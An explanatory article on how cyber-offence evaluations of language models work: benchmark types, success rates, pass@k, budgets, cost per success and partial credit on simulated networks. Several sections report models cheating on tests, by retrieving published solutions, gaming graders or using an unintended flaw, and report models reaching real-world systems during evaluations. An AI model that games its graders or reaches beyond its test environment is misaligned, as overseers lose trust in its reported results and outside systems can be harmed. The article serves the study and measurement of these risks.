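# Measuring how well language models attack and defend computer systems

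## What a cyber test of a language model measures

A cyber test, or cyber evaluation, of a language model measures how well the model attacks computer systems or helps protect them. AI companies run these tests before they release a model, as do private testing firms, university groups and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Early tests were quizzes about security, while some recent ones have the model try to break into a simulated company network without help. Developers use the results to decide whether a model needs extra safeguards before release, and policymakers use them to gauge what malicious users could do with it.

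### Models, agents and flaws

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. To find out whether it can hack, testers usually connect it to tools such as a command line, so that it can issue a command, read the output and choose its next step. A model connected in this way is called an agent, and the software that supplies its tools, its memory and the loop in which it acts is called a scaffold. Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, found that the match between model and scaffold could change results by a factor of up to 2.6 in contests where agents attack and defend at the same time. A cyber score therefore measures a model together with its scaffold, and a capable model can score poorly because its scaffold is bad.

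A vulnerability is a flaw in a system that an attacker could use. An exploit is a working way to use that flaw to get something the system should not allow, such as access to another customer's records. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the system's maintainers don't know about, so they have no fix ready. Finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate skills, and some tests measure only one of them. For example, ExploitGym, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) covered in *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), gives the agent an input that already triggers the flaw. The agent must turn that input into a working exploit, across 898 cases in ordinary programs, a browser engine and the Linux kernel.

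### The main kinds of test

Knowledge questions are the easiest kind of test to run because a program can mark the answers. SecEval has more than 2,000 multiple-choice questions, and CyberMetric has about 10,000. A high score is weak evidence of practical skill, though. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues found that leading models scored around 70% on security knowledge but only 20–40% in multi-step contests against an opponent.

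A capture-the-flag task is a self-contained security puzzle like those used in hacking competitions. The solver has to exploit a weakness to recover a hidden string, called the flag. Cybench, a widely used set, has 40 of these puzzles. Testers like the format because a program can check the string, so no expert has to judge the work. According to *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026), the drawback is that a puzzle typically has a single, preselected target and no active defences.

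Other tests use vulnerabilities from real software. The agent receives a program with a previously reported vulnerability and has to reproduce it, which means showing that it can be triggered. CyberGym contains 1,507 such vulnerabilities. These tests are better evidence than puzzles of how an agent handles real code, but *AgentCyberRange* (2026) notes that they mainly stop at reproduction and so leave out much of what an intruder does, such as moving from one machine to the next.

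A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines in which an attack or a defence takes many steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, describes a range called The Last Ones. It has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance of a company network to complete control of it, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them.

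A few testers now test models on real products. Irregular, a private testing firm, runs a suite called FrontierCyber. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes the suite as current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with a verifiable goal and no planted flaw. Defenders can use the same approach on their own systems. When AISI had several models search its own platform, each found a problem worth patching. One problem took five steps to exploit, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

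Trials with people measure uplift, which is how much a model's help improves a person's results. Researchers randomly give participants either the model or another tool, such as a search engine, and compare the two groups' results. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, lists such trials alongside red-teaming, in which security experts probe a model however they choose, looking for behaviour that a standard test would miss.

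Any of these formats could test defence as well as attack, but most published work is on attack. Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, found no benchmark that checks both whether an agent is good at security work and whether it is safe to deploy.

### One attempt, from prompt to score

To see what goes into a score, suppose a tester builds a small website for an imaginary lending library and runs it in a container, a sealed-off software environment. The tester plants one flaw in the site, along with a file containing a random string. An ordinary visitor can't read the file, but someone who exploits the flaw can.

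The tester then writes the prompt, telling the model that it is a security expert in a capture-the-flag exercise, giving it the site's address, listing what is off limits and asking for the flag. Real prompts have much the same parts. OpenAI, describing an AISI exercise from the summer of 2026, mentions an expert role, three connected environments to compromise, a final flag to retrieve, the networks in scope and several systems out of scope. Our tester also sets a budget of two million tokens, which are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

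The agent explores the site, guesses where the weakness might be, tries the guess and fails, then tries something else. After 140 commands and 900,000 tokens, it reads the file and submits the string. A grading program compares the string with a copy of the flag kept outside the container and gives the attempt a score of one because they match. An agent that had found the flaw and explained it correctly, but ran out of tokens before reading the file, would have scored zero. The tester resets the site and runs the task nine more times. Six of the ten attempts succeed, so the tester reports a success rate of 60%.

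That figure shows that the model produced the right string six times, but not how. Abdelnabi and colleagues describe a fictional benchmark, BrokenBench, that stores its answers on the machine hosting the test. In one scenario, the agent accesses the answers and earns full marks without analysing a single program. In another, the agent's own test code crashes, and the grader credits the agent with a discovery. Neither failure would show in the score, so Abdelnabi and colleagues want testers to monitor the agent's reasoning, tool use and file access as well as its final answer.

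### Three readings of a score

Even if all six successes were genuine, a reader may take the 60% as a measure of the model's best ability, of how the product that customers use will behave, or of how much harm is likely to follow. Each of these interpretations needs different evidence.

Most cyber tests try to measure what a model can do. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* calls a model "cyber-capable" if it can perform attack tasks when scaffolded as an agent, and the label implies nothing about intent, deployment or harm. Testers who want to know the most a model can do give it good tools and a generous budget. They often also have the developer remove its safeguards, the trained refusals and filters that stop a released model from helping with attacks. AISI tested models this way on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that is its hardest range. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero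 Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, and warns that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards engaged. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling". It is a lower bound on the models' ability because passing one range does not show where they would have failed.

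The product a company releases can differ from the model that was tested. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards than the version AISI had tested, and with extra vetting for anyone who wanted wider access. Learning what that product will do requires testing it as sold. The Frontier Model Forum describes testing before any safety measures are added, after the safeguards are in place, and as near to release as possible. Low scores are also ambiguous, because a model may fail a task or decline it. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes a test by the consultancy in which one model declined a task because it had no credentials, while a related model tuned for security work carried out the same task.

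Harm depends on many things that no test of a model includes, such as who wants to attack whom, how well the victims protect themselves, and whether attackers already have easier methods. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reported in September that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks. This is only slightly reassuring, since attacks can go unnoticed and criminals may take time to adopt new tools. But it does show that models' abilities can rise steeply for months without a matching change in recorded harm.

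### What "realistic" means

Testers often defend a benchmark as realistic, a word that covers several features which a reader can check one at a time.

The flaws in a test may be real or planted, and the difference seems to matter a great deal because planted flaws are meant to be found. In Booz Allen's test, all nine models scored near the maximum against a planted flaw but zero against a real, unseen one in a large production library. This limit was not permanent, as Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several zero-days in widely used software and mobile devices, although it solved none of FrontierCyber's "Elite" challenges.

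AISI designed The Last Ones with a path for the attacker to follow, but the models had to find their own in Zero Energy, which has no such path.

Test ranges leave out defenders more often than any other feature of real networks. The ranges that AISI used in April had no active defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. Zero Energy added automated controls, but still had no security team to watch and respond. The size of the resulting error is hard to judge. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* claims that attackers' success fell to between 0% and 55% once an automated defender began changing the network's rules during the attack. That spread is very wide, and the company is promoting its own defensive software. On Irregular's narrower tasks, average success at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities rose from 85% with GPT-5.6 Sol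 to 100% with GPT-6 Astra, but average success on the "Evasion" tasks rose only from 51% to 52%. If a model must stay unnoticed to attack a defended network, undefended ranges may overstate how fast models are getting better at attacking defended networks.

Starting access also varies. AISI says its ranges begin at initial network access, so a success there does not show whether the model could have got in from outside. On Zero Energy, a configuration mistake gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. The models had no login details, but AISI treats the runs as if the attacker already had a foothold. It plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

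The prompt can give the model information that an attacker would otherwise have to find. A capture-the-flag prompt reveals that a weakness exists and roughly where it is, while the Frontier Model Forum points out that a real intruder has no such clear objective. Limits on time and budget can also affect the result. AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt on The Last Ones, and Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was still making progress when it reached that limit. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, but AISI acknowledges that more time, more tokens or different prompting might have changed the outcome.

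AISI deliberately gave models internet access in one 2026 exercise, reasoning that a capable human attacker would have it. But an agent that can search the web may find a published solution, and Abdelnabi and colleagues warn that it will then appear capable when it is largely retrieving an answer. Internet access also creates a safety risk. Martin reports that models from four companies reached real-world systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026. AISI kept internet access off for Zero Energy.

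The table sets out how the kinds of test usually compare. It omits budget and internet access, which testers choose afresh for each study.

| Kind of test | Flaws | Route | Defenders | Starting access | Information supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | No live system | – | – | – | The question |
| Capture-the-flag tasks | Usually planted | One target, chosen in advance | None, except in attack-and-defence contests | Contact with the target | Target and goal |
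| Known flaws | Real, already reported | One prepackaged flaw | Rarely any | The vulnerable program | Varies; sometimes a triggering input |
| Cyber ranges | Mostly planted | Laid out in The Last Ones, open in Zero Energy | Automated controls at most in AISI's ranges | Usually inside the network | Goal and scope |
| Real products | Real, possibly undiscovered | Open | The product's own protections | Varies by task | A security goal |
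| Trials with people | Depends on the task | Depends on the task | Depends on the task | Depends on the task | Same task for both groups; only one has the model |

A test can be realistic in one respect and artificial in another. FrontierCyber uses real products, but for one browser task Irregular disabled a protective layer that ordinary users have, so the exploit alone would not have taken over a normally configured browser. More realism also does not always make a test harder. Zero Energy is smaller than most corporate networks and has no cloud systems or real users, which gives an attacker fewer ways in but also less to search.

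These differences are large enough to change how capable a single model appears. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of Irregular's 22 narrow tasks at least once, averaged 59% on Irregular's multi-stage scenarios, and solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%) on FrontierCyber. These figures count different things, so quoting one as the model's "hacking score" involves a choice about what to measure.

### Why the tests ran short in 2026

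AISI has tracked these abilities since 2023, first with chat-based questions, then with capture-the-flag tasks, then with ranges. In 2024 the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, and a later version of it also completed AISI's other range, Cooling Tower. By then AISI had concluded that environments without defences would soon be so easy that they could not distinguish between the strongest models. Researchers call a test saturated when it can still identify a weak model but can no longer rank strong ones.

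Private testers had the same problem. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* presented a suite of multi-step scenarios that no model had solved. GPT-6 Astra has since solved nine out of ten scenarios at least once on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's benchmark of that type. In July, Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* quoted David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, who called the public benchmarks "useless" and said that his company's agents had surpassed all of them within four weeks. Slater sells an alternative to such tests, so his claims warrant some skepticism, but AISI sells nothing and had come to a similar view of its own ranges.

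Governments needed answers at the time. US federal agencies had until 1 August to set up a classified process for benchmarking frontier models, and in the same month OpenAI announced that it could not rule out its highest level of cyber risk for the forthcoming Astra model. AISI took five months to design, build and secure Zero Energy, but the Astra models solved it the first time AISI used it. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a post by AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

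## Success rates, repeated attempts and budgets

The lending-library agent's 60% is a success rate, the share of attempts that reach the stated goal. When a test has many tasks, testers usually calculate the rate for each task and average those rates. They call this average pass@1 because it estimates the chance that one attempt at a typical task will succeed.

Pass@k is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If k is four, a task that the model solves once and fails three times still counts as fully solved.

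Pass@1 is the more useful figure for a company that wants an agent to check its systems every night, because it measures how reliably the agent works. An attacker who can try again after each failure needs only one success, so pass@k is closer to what that attacker could achieve. Neither figure gives the chance that every attempt succeeds. At a 60% success rate, the chance that four independent attempts all succeed is only 13%.

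Testers often run more than k attempts and use all of them to estimate pass@k. Suppose that c of n attempts at a task succeeded. The chance that k attempts, picked at random from the n, include at least one success is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For the library site, n is 10 and c is 6. There are 45 ways to pick two of the ten attempts, and six of those pairs contain only failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 6/45, or 87%. Only one of the 210 possible sets of four contains nothing but failures, so pass@4 is 99.5%.

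Across a whole test, pass@k also depends on how failures are spread across tasks. Suppose models A and B each have a pass@1 of 50% on ten tasks. Model A always solves the same five tasks and never solves the rest, while model B has a 50% chance of solving any task on each attempt. Model A's pass@4 is still 50%, but model B's is about 94%, because model B has only a one in sixteen chance of failing all four attempts at a given task.

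### A worked example: SRE-Bench

SRE-Bench tests reverse engineering, or working out what a program does from its compiled file (a binary) without seeing the source code. Experts spent over 5,000 hours building the test, according to *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues, 2026). They wrote 19 programs from scratch so that none could have appeared in a model's training data. The programs include games, firmware and imitation malware, and average about 17,000 lines of code. They compiled the programs in different ways and added protections against analysis to some versions, which produced 262 binaries. Each binary has six tasks, and a model must complete all six to fully solve it.

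OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a pass@4 of 99.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, gives pass@1 figures of 88.0% and 55.9%, respectively. The table compares the reported pass@4 with the pass@4 we would expect if attempts were independent and all the binaries were equally hard.

| Model | Pass@1 | Expected pass@4 if all binaries were equally hard | Reported pass@4 | Binaries never solved |
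|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.0% | 99.98% | 99.2% | 2 of 262 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.9% | 96.2% | 68.7% | 82 of 262 |

If each attempt failed independently with probability 44.1%, Sol would fail all four attempts on 3.8% of the binaries (0.441⁴), or about ten. It actually left 82 unsolved, so its failures must fall largely on the same binaries. If its 55.9% pass@1 is an average over the same four attempts, Sol succeeded in about 81% of its attempts on the binaries that it solved at least once. It resembles model A more than model B, and further attempts would help it less than you would expect from its pass@1.

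In Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, every model solved the same nine of the ten challenges.

The 262 binaries also come from only 19 programs, so a model that can't make sense of one program will probably fail on many versions of it.

Another weakness of pass@4 as a measure of usefulness is that someone has to recognise the right answer. This is easy when the answer is a flag that opens something, but much harder for an analyst with four conflicting accounts of a piece of malware and no grading program. Spence and colleagues found that picking out the correct candidate remained a significant challenge even with Astra's near-perfect pass@4. The 88.0% is therefore more relevant to that analyst.

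Claims that a model solved something "at least once" are also pass@k figures, and are hard to interpret without k, the number of attempts. OpenAI reports that Sol solved six of ten scenarios on Irregular's CyScenarioBench at least once, but doesn't give the number of attempts. Sol's average success rate on the benchmark was 27%.

### How much a small sample can tell

A model that succeeds in six of ten attempts may have a true success rate above or below 60%. Researchers usually express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range built by a method that captures the true rate at least 95% of the time. The intervals below are exact, meaning they are calculated directly from the probability of each possible number of successes.

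| Result | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0–31% |
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 7–65% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 26–88% |
| 60 of 100 | 60% | 50–70% |
| 12 of 12 | 100% | 74–100% |

A model that scores three out of ten may be just as good as one that scores six. Ten straight failures are compatible with a success rate of almost a third, which matters if a developer cites them as evidence that a model lacks a dangerous skill.

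Some published benchmarks are small. *CrackMeBench* (David and Gervais, 2026) tested three models on twelve generated reverse-engineering puzzles, allowing five minutes and three scored submissions per puzzle. GPT-5.5 solved eleven, Claude Opus 4.7 solved seven and Kimi K2 solved five. By Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two such scores, two equally good models would differ by at least as much as GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 about 15% of the time, and by at least as much as GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2 about 3% of the time. Twelve puzzles were therefore probably enough to show that GPT-5.5 is better than Kimi K2, but not that it is better than Opus 4.7.

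Repeating the same tasks reduces the uncertainty in a success rate less than adding new ones does. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, ran models three times on each of 39 puzzles from Cybench, the capture-the-flag set. In a June run, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 74.4% of its 117 attempts. Three attempts at one puzzle tend to succeed or fail together, so treating all 117 as independent would give too narrow an interval, roughly 66–82%. The researchers instead drew 39 puzzles at random from the set, allowing repeats, kept all three results for each and recalculated the score. Doing this many times, a method called bootstrapping, gave an interval of 62–86%.

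When models attempt the same puzzles, comparing them puzzle by puzzle can be more precise than comparing their separate intervals. On Cybench, GPT-5.5's interval was 87–99% and DeepSeek v4 Flash's was 77–95%, so the two overlapped. But when Kassianik and colleagues compared the models' results on each puzzle, GPT-5.5 led by 7.7 percentage points, with an interval of 1.7 to 15.4. This is reasonable evidence that GPT-5.5 is better at puzzles of this kind, at least with the study's scaffold and spending limit.

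### How testers check success

Evaluators even have to choose how to match a submitted flag against the correct one. Kassianik and colleagues ignored capitalization, accepted any answer that contained the flag, and let the agent submit up to three answers per attempt. The extra submissions give the agent more chances to guess, although a long random flag is still very hard to guess.

Other tests give credit for progress. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets towards taking control of a browser's JavaScript engine, using 16 milestones for each of 41 known vulnerabilities. OpenAI pools the milestones reached over five attempts and gives full marks if any attempt ends with the model running its own code. Astra's ExploitBench score of 100% is therefore a best-of-five result and doesn't mean that every attempt succeeded.

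An automatic check can also count cheating as success. Hamin and Edelman, writing in late 2025 for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, say a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how the tester built the task. They describe two kinds of cheating. In solution contamination, the model finds information that gives away the answer. In grader gaming, it satisfies the scoring program without doing the intended work. When CAISI searched its old test records, it found that models had succeeded by cheating in at least 0.3% of attempts on Cybench and at least 4.8% on its internal version of CVE-Bench, a test of exploiting known vulnerabilities.

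On Cybench, CAISI confirmed three cases in which GPT-5 found published solutions online and one in which o3, an earlier OpenAI model, did the same. On CVE-Bench, several models produced the effect the grader checked for without using the intended vulnerability. These cases clustered in a few of the 15 tasks, so a modest average can hide a task whose score is badly wrong. People reviewed every successful case, but the search tool may have missed others. *CVE-Bench v2.0* reports that closing two loopholes in the benchmark lowered agents' success rates.

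Attempts to cheat are much more common than successes. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, an automated monitor found attempts by every model AISI checked. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI's staff also read transcripts by hand before publishing a capability result, and they know of no successful cheating in AISI's published results. AISI says both methods may become less effective as models improve.

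It isn't always obvious whether an unexpected solution should count. In one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the specified vulnerability, then recalled a different one and used it to run its own code. OpenAI cites this as a reason the 100% score may be inflated. A real attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked, but a tester learns little from this about whether the model can develop an exploit from a new bug report. ExploitGym has a stricter check. The model has to retrieve a freshly generated flag from the target, and a second model then judges whether the exploit used the intended vulnerability.

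Testers can look for shortcuts before they release a benchmark. While building SRE-Bench, Spence and colleagues ran agents on unfinished tasks to see whether they could earn credit without any reverse engineering. In one early program, an agent found a readable label that revealed a hidden feature. The team removed the label and added an automatic check for similar leaks.

Grading errors can also lower scores. OpenAI found that the public grader for SEC-bench Pro, a test of finding vulnerabilities, couldn't reliably trace a crash to its cause, which limited how high models could score. OpenAI had another agent audit the work and repeat the diagnosis. Changing the grader like this can change a score even if the model stays the same, so scores from before and after aren't directly comparable.

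### The budget is part of the result

Every attempt needs limits, which testers may set on the tokens, turns (rounds of action and response), time or money an agent uses. A success rate is the share of attempts that succeed within those limits.

OpenAI's launch results for Astra show how a turn limit can affect scores. On a version of ExploitBench that OpenAI built from 20 recent browser vulnerabilities, Astra scored 39.0% and Sol scored 5.5%. In a footnote, OpenAI calls Sol's score an artefact of the test's 300-turn limit and says that Sol reached 11.5% at similar settings when it hit fewer limits. Using that higher score, Astra's result is a little over three times Sol's, rather than about seven times. OpenAI's comparison tables also show each model's best score at any reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts. Taking the best of several noisy scores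 tends to raise the result slightly.

Sol's SRE-Bench score varied even more. Spence and colleagues found that Sol, run with standard public settings, fully solved 31.5% of the binaries graded. OpenAI reported 55.9% with no spending cap and the model's safeguards switched off, so the budget may account for only part of the difference.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes how AISI and Irregular tested the effect of budgets directly. They ran models from November 2025 and earlier on some of their private tasks, with much larger budgets than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. A model can only process a limited amount of text at once, so AISI gave its agents a tool that condensed their earlier work so they could continue.

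The agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models' ability. Newer models also gained more from the larger budget than older ones, which tended to lose track of their work or get stuck. A low limit therefore lowers scores and can also hide how much better the newer models are.

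AISI found that success rates rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the tokens used, so each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, each adding a little over five points. The pattern has to break down eventually, because a success rate can't exceed 100%, but within the range AISI tested there was no obvious budget at which to stop.

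AISI's runs cost about $10 each on average and always less than $60, but a full evaluation needs many tasks and several attempts at each. AISI warns that its samples were large enough to show the trend but too small to measure the success rates precisely. It also couldn't fully separate the models' contribution from the scaffolds'. Results from METR, another testing organisation, suggest that the trend may not hold for all software engineering tasks.

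If testers record how much of the budget each attempt had used when it succeeded, they can estimate the success rate for a smaller budget without a new experiment. They count only the successes that fell within the smaller limit. Kassianik and colleagues did this by replaying finished attempts and marking each as a failure once its cost passed $0.80. They hadn't told the agents their spending limit. An agent told its limit might have worked differently under a smaller one, which would have made the replay less reliable.

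### Cost per success

If an attacker can keep trying, the cost of an attempt matters as much as its chance of success. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes measuring the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This equals the average cost of an attempt divided by the success rate.

In one of Irregular's examples, a model solved a cryptography challenge in 1.7% of attempts, at an average of $3.81 per attempt. Even at that low success rate, the expected cost per success is $224. Another challenge required moving between machines and exploiting a recently published vulnerability. The model succeeded 4.16% of the time at $40.18 per attempt, or $965 per success. The successful attempts themselves cost only $2.87 and $7.15 on average, because they ended early while many failures ran to the limit. Those averages exclude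 the failed attempts, which account for most of the cost of getting a success.

An expected cost is an average, so an attacker may have to spend more. At a success rate of 1.7%, someone who spends $224 has about a 36% chance of not succeeding at all. The estimate can also be very rough when successes are rare. For example, a rate of 4.16% could come from one success in 24 attempts. In that case, the 95% interval for the rate would run from about 0.1% to 21%, and the cost per success could be anything from about $190 to $38,000.

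Cost per success best suits the attackers Irregular has in mind, criminals who can choose among many targets and lose little by failing. For a government agency trying to enter one well-guarded network, a failed attempt may alert the defenders and close off the route, so the chance of success in the first few tries matters more than the cost. If a model never succeeds, the cost per success is undefined. Irregular suggests reporting how much the tester spent before giving up, since failure after $10,000 is far stronger evidence that the model can't do the task than failure after $2.

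Cost per success also changes with the budget, usually in a U shape. Suppose a tester makes 100 attempts at one task. With a limit of $1 per attempt, one succeeds, so the cost per success is $100. With a $5 limit, 25 succeed at a total cost of $450, or $18 per success. With a $20 limit, 30 succeed, but the 70 failures cost $1,400, which brings the total to about $1,535, or $51 per success. AISI and Irregular found curves of this shape on their harder tasks.

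AISI suggests using the bottom of the curve to choose a budget that doesn't waste money. That makes sense for estimating what an attack would cost an efficient attacker, but it is less suitable for finding the limit of a model's ability, because success rates can keep rising after the cheapest point. In the example, a tester who stopped at $5 would miss the last five successes, and on a harder task, late successes might be the only ones.

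### Cybench, from hard test to bargain

Cybench shows how quickly success rates and prices can change. Its puzzles come from four professional-level hacking competitions. It also divides puzzles into smaller questions so that testers can give partial credit to models that can't finish on their own. The headline score is the share of puzzles that a model solves without these questions.

Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* puts the top Cybench score at about 10% in early 2024. Most models stayed below 25% through the end of that year. Scores then climbed steeply in the second half of 2025, reaching 82% that November. This history is approximate, because some developers ran only a subset of the puzzles and Cybench's maintainers lowered some older scores over contamination, where a test's answers have reached the model. By May 2026, GPT-5.5 was solving 94.1% in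 trials by Kassianik and colleagues, so the test was close to saturated.

Kassianik and colleagues measured what the successes cost. They gave every model the same basic scaffold, with a command line and Python, and ran each of 39 puzzles three times. Most attempts were capped at $2.10, and any attempt that exceeded its cap counted as a failure. The costs include the models' tokens but not computing infrastructure or staff time.

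| Model | Cap per attempt | Success rate | Total cost | Reported cost per solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $2.10 | 94.1% | $42.47 | $1.16 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | $2.10 | 86.4% | $48.88 | $1.45 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $2.10 | 79.5% | $40.66 | $1.31 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (July run) | $2.10 | 76.2% | $94.58 | $3.18 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash (replayed) | $0.80 | 76.1% | $30.43 | $1.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $2.10 | 65.8% | $36.63 | $1.43 |
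| DeepSeek v4 Pro | $0.75 | 43.9% | $64.58 | $3.78 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $2.10 | 9.4% | $1.55 | $0.42 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $2.10 | 0.0% | $1.64 | – |

The last column divides the total cost of all three rounds by the average number of puzzles solved in one round, so it is three times the cost per success as Irregular defines it. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 110 of 117 attempts for $42.47, which is about 39 cents per success by Irregular's definition. Every model's figure is tripled in the same way, so comparisons between models still hold, but the figures aren't directly comparable with Irregular's.

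The average cost per solve can also be much lower than the cost of each additional solve. DeepSeek v4 Flash had the lowest reported cost per solve at the lower cap, at $1.03. Raising the cap to $2.10 increased its total cost by $18.45 and let it solve about four more puzzles, at roughly $4.60 each. With the higher cap, Claude Opus 4.8 gained 18.8 percentage points in the June run, while GPT-5.5 gained only 2.6 because it had already solved most of its puzzles for less than $0.80 each. A larger budget helped much less consistently on the study's defensive task, investigating security logs.

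GPT-5.6 Sol has by far the lowest cost per solve in the table, at $0.42, but it solved only 9.4% of the puzzles. Sol refused 106 of its 117 attempts, which explains both figures, since a refusal costs almost nothing and the other 11 attempts all succeeded. A buyer who sorted the table by cost per solve would put Sol first despite its low solve rate. Paying for more attempts would not necessarily help, because the formula assumes that each attempt has the same chance of success, and a model that refuses a task once may well refuse it again.

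The same problem can arise without refusals, because an agent that gives up early on hard puzzles avoids the expensive failures that raise other agents' averages. Cost per success is therefore safest for comparing agents on a single task, or on a set of tasks they all solve. A comparison across a whole benchmark should also include the success rate.

In a later run, after OpenAI had verified the researchers' account, Sol solved 87.2% of the puzzles. Kassianik and colleagues caution that other things may have changed between the two runs. They published no cost for the later run, and the $0.42 can't be used to estimate it, because it came from 11 attempts that may have been at unusually easy puzzles.

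## Progress through simulated networks

If testers measure only the success rate, an agent that takes control of half of a simulated company's network scores the same as one that never gets past the first machine. This matters little for a short puzzle, but every model may score zero for a long time on a cyber range with dozens of steps. Testers therefore often give partial credit by scoring how far an attempt got as well as whether it finished.

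### Ways to give partial credit

The simplest measure is the number of steps completed. The range's designers break the attack into a list of steps, decide what counts as passing each one, and average the number passed over all attempts. Some testers group the steps into larger milestones, such as gaining control of a first machine. Others report the furthest stage an agent reached, often in its best attempt. The best result tends to improve with more attempts, so it is closer to pass@k than to an average.

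Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, gave ten models partial credit on ten hacking puzzles, each of which involved breaking into a virtual machine. They turned published solutions into lists of checkpoints, then had a language model read the logs and judge which checkpoints each agent had passed. In preliminary tests, no agent had recovered the final flag from any of the ten machines, so a success rate would have been zero for every model. The best model passed 35% of the checkpoints on average. The researchers set a price limit when choosing models, so this result doesn't show what the strongest models could do.

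Partial credit is especially useful on long attacks because the success rate can stay near zero while a model improves a lot. Suppose a range has 32 steps, an agent has the same chance p of passing each one, and its first failure ends the attempt. The agent finishes with probability p³² and completes p(1 − p³²)/(1 − p) steps on average.

| Chance of passing each step | Average steps completed | Attempts that finish |
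|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 96% | 17.5 | 27% |
| 99% | 27.2 | 72% |

Raising the success rate per step from 80% to 90% more than doubles how far the agent gets, but ten attempts at either rate would probably include no complete attack. Raising it from 90% to 99% makes a complete attack the usual result instead of a rare one. Real agents can retry a failed step, and real steps aren't equally hard, so the table shows only the general pattern.

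Partial credit can be misleading because some steps are harder than others. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne et al., 2026) tested seven models on The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step range. The best attempt completed 22 steps (69%), but the researchers estimate that those steps would take an expert only about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole range (43%). Weighting each step by expert time would help, but those estimates are also uncertain. AISI later estimated 20 hours for the same 32 steps.

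A fixed list can also penalise an agent for taking a different route. This wasn't a problem for Al-Kaswan and colleagues, because each of their puzzles has a single solution path. In a larger network, an agent might find a shortcut from the third step to the twentieth and lose credit for the steps in between, unless the tester counted them as passed.

Finally, two agents that complete the same average number of steps can differ in how often they finish. Suppose two agents each attempt a ten-step range four times. One completes five steps every time, while the other completes all ten steps twice and none twice. Both average five steps, but only the second ever takes over the network. The second is far more useful to an attacker who can keep trying.

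### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

Folkerts and colleagues compared models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens per attempt, GPT-4o, the oldest, completed an average of 1.7 steps of The Last Ones, while Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. No model completed every step, so the rate of full completion would have shown no progress over those eighteen months.

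Larger token budgets helped here, as they did on AISI's shorter tasks. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps in AISI's tests at the higher limit. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, AISI averaged results over 15 attempts up to 10 million tokens but only five up to 100 million, so the later part of that model's curve is less certain.

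In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in three of its ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, six more than Opus 4.6 with the same budget. Most of that lead came from the three complete attempts, which the two averages alone don't show. Those three account for 96 of Mythos Preview's roughly 220 steps, so its other seven attempts averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average of 16.

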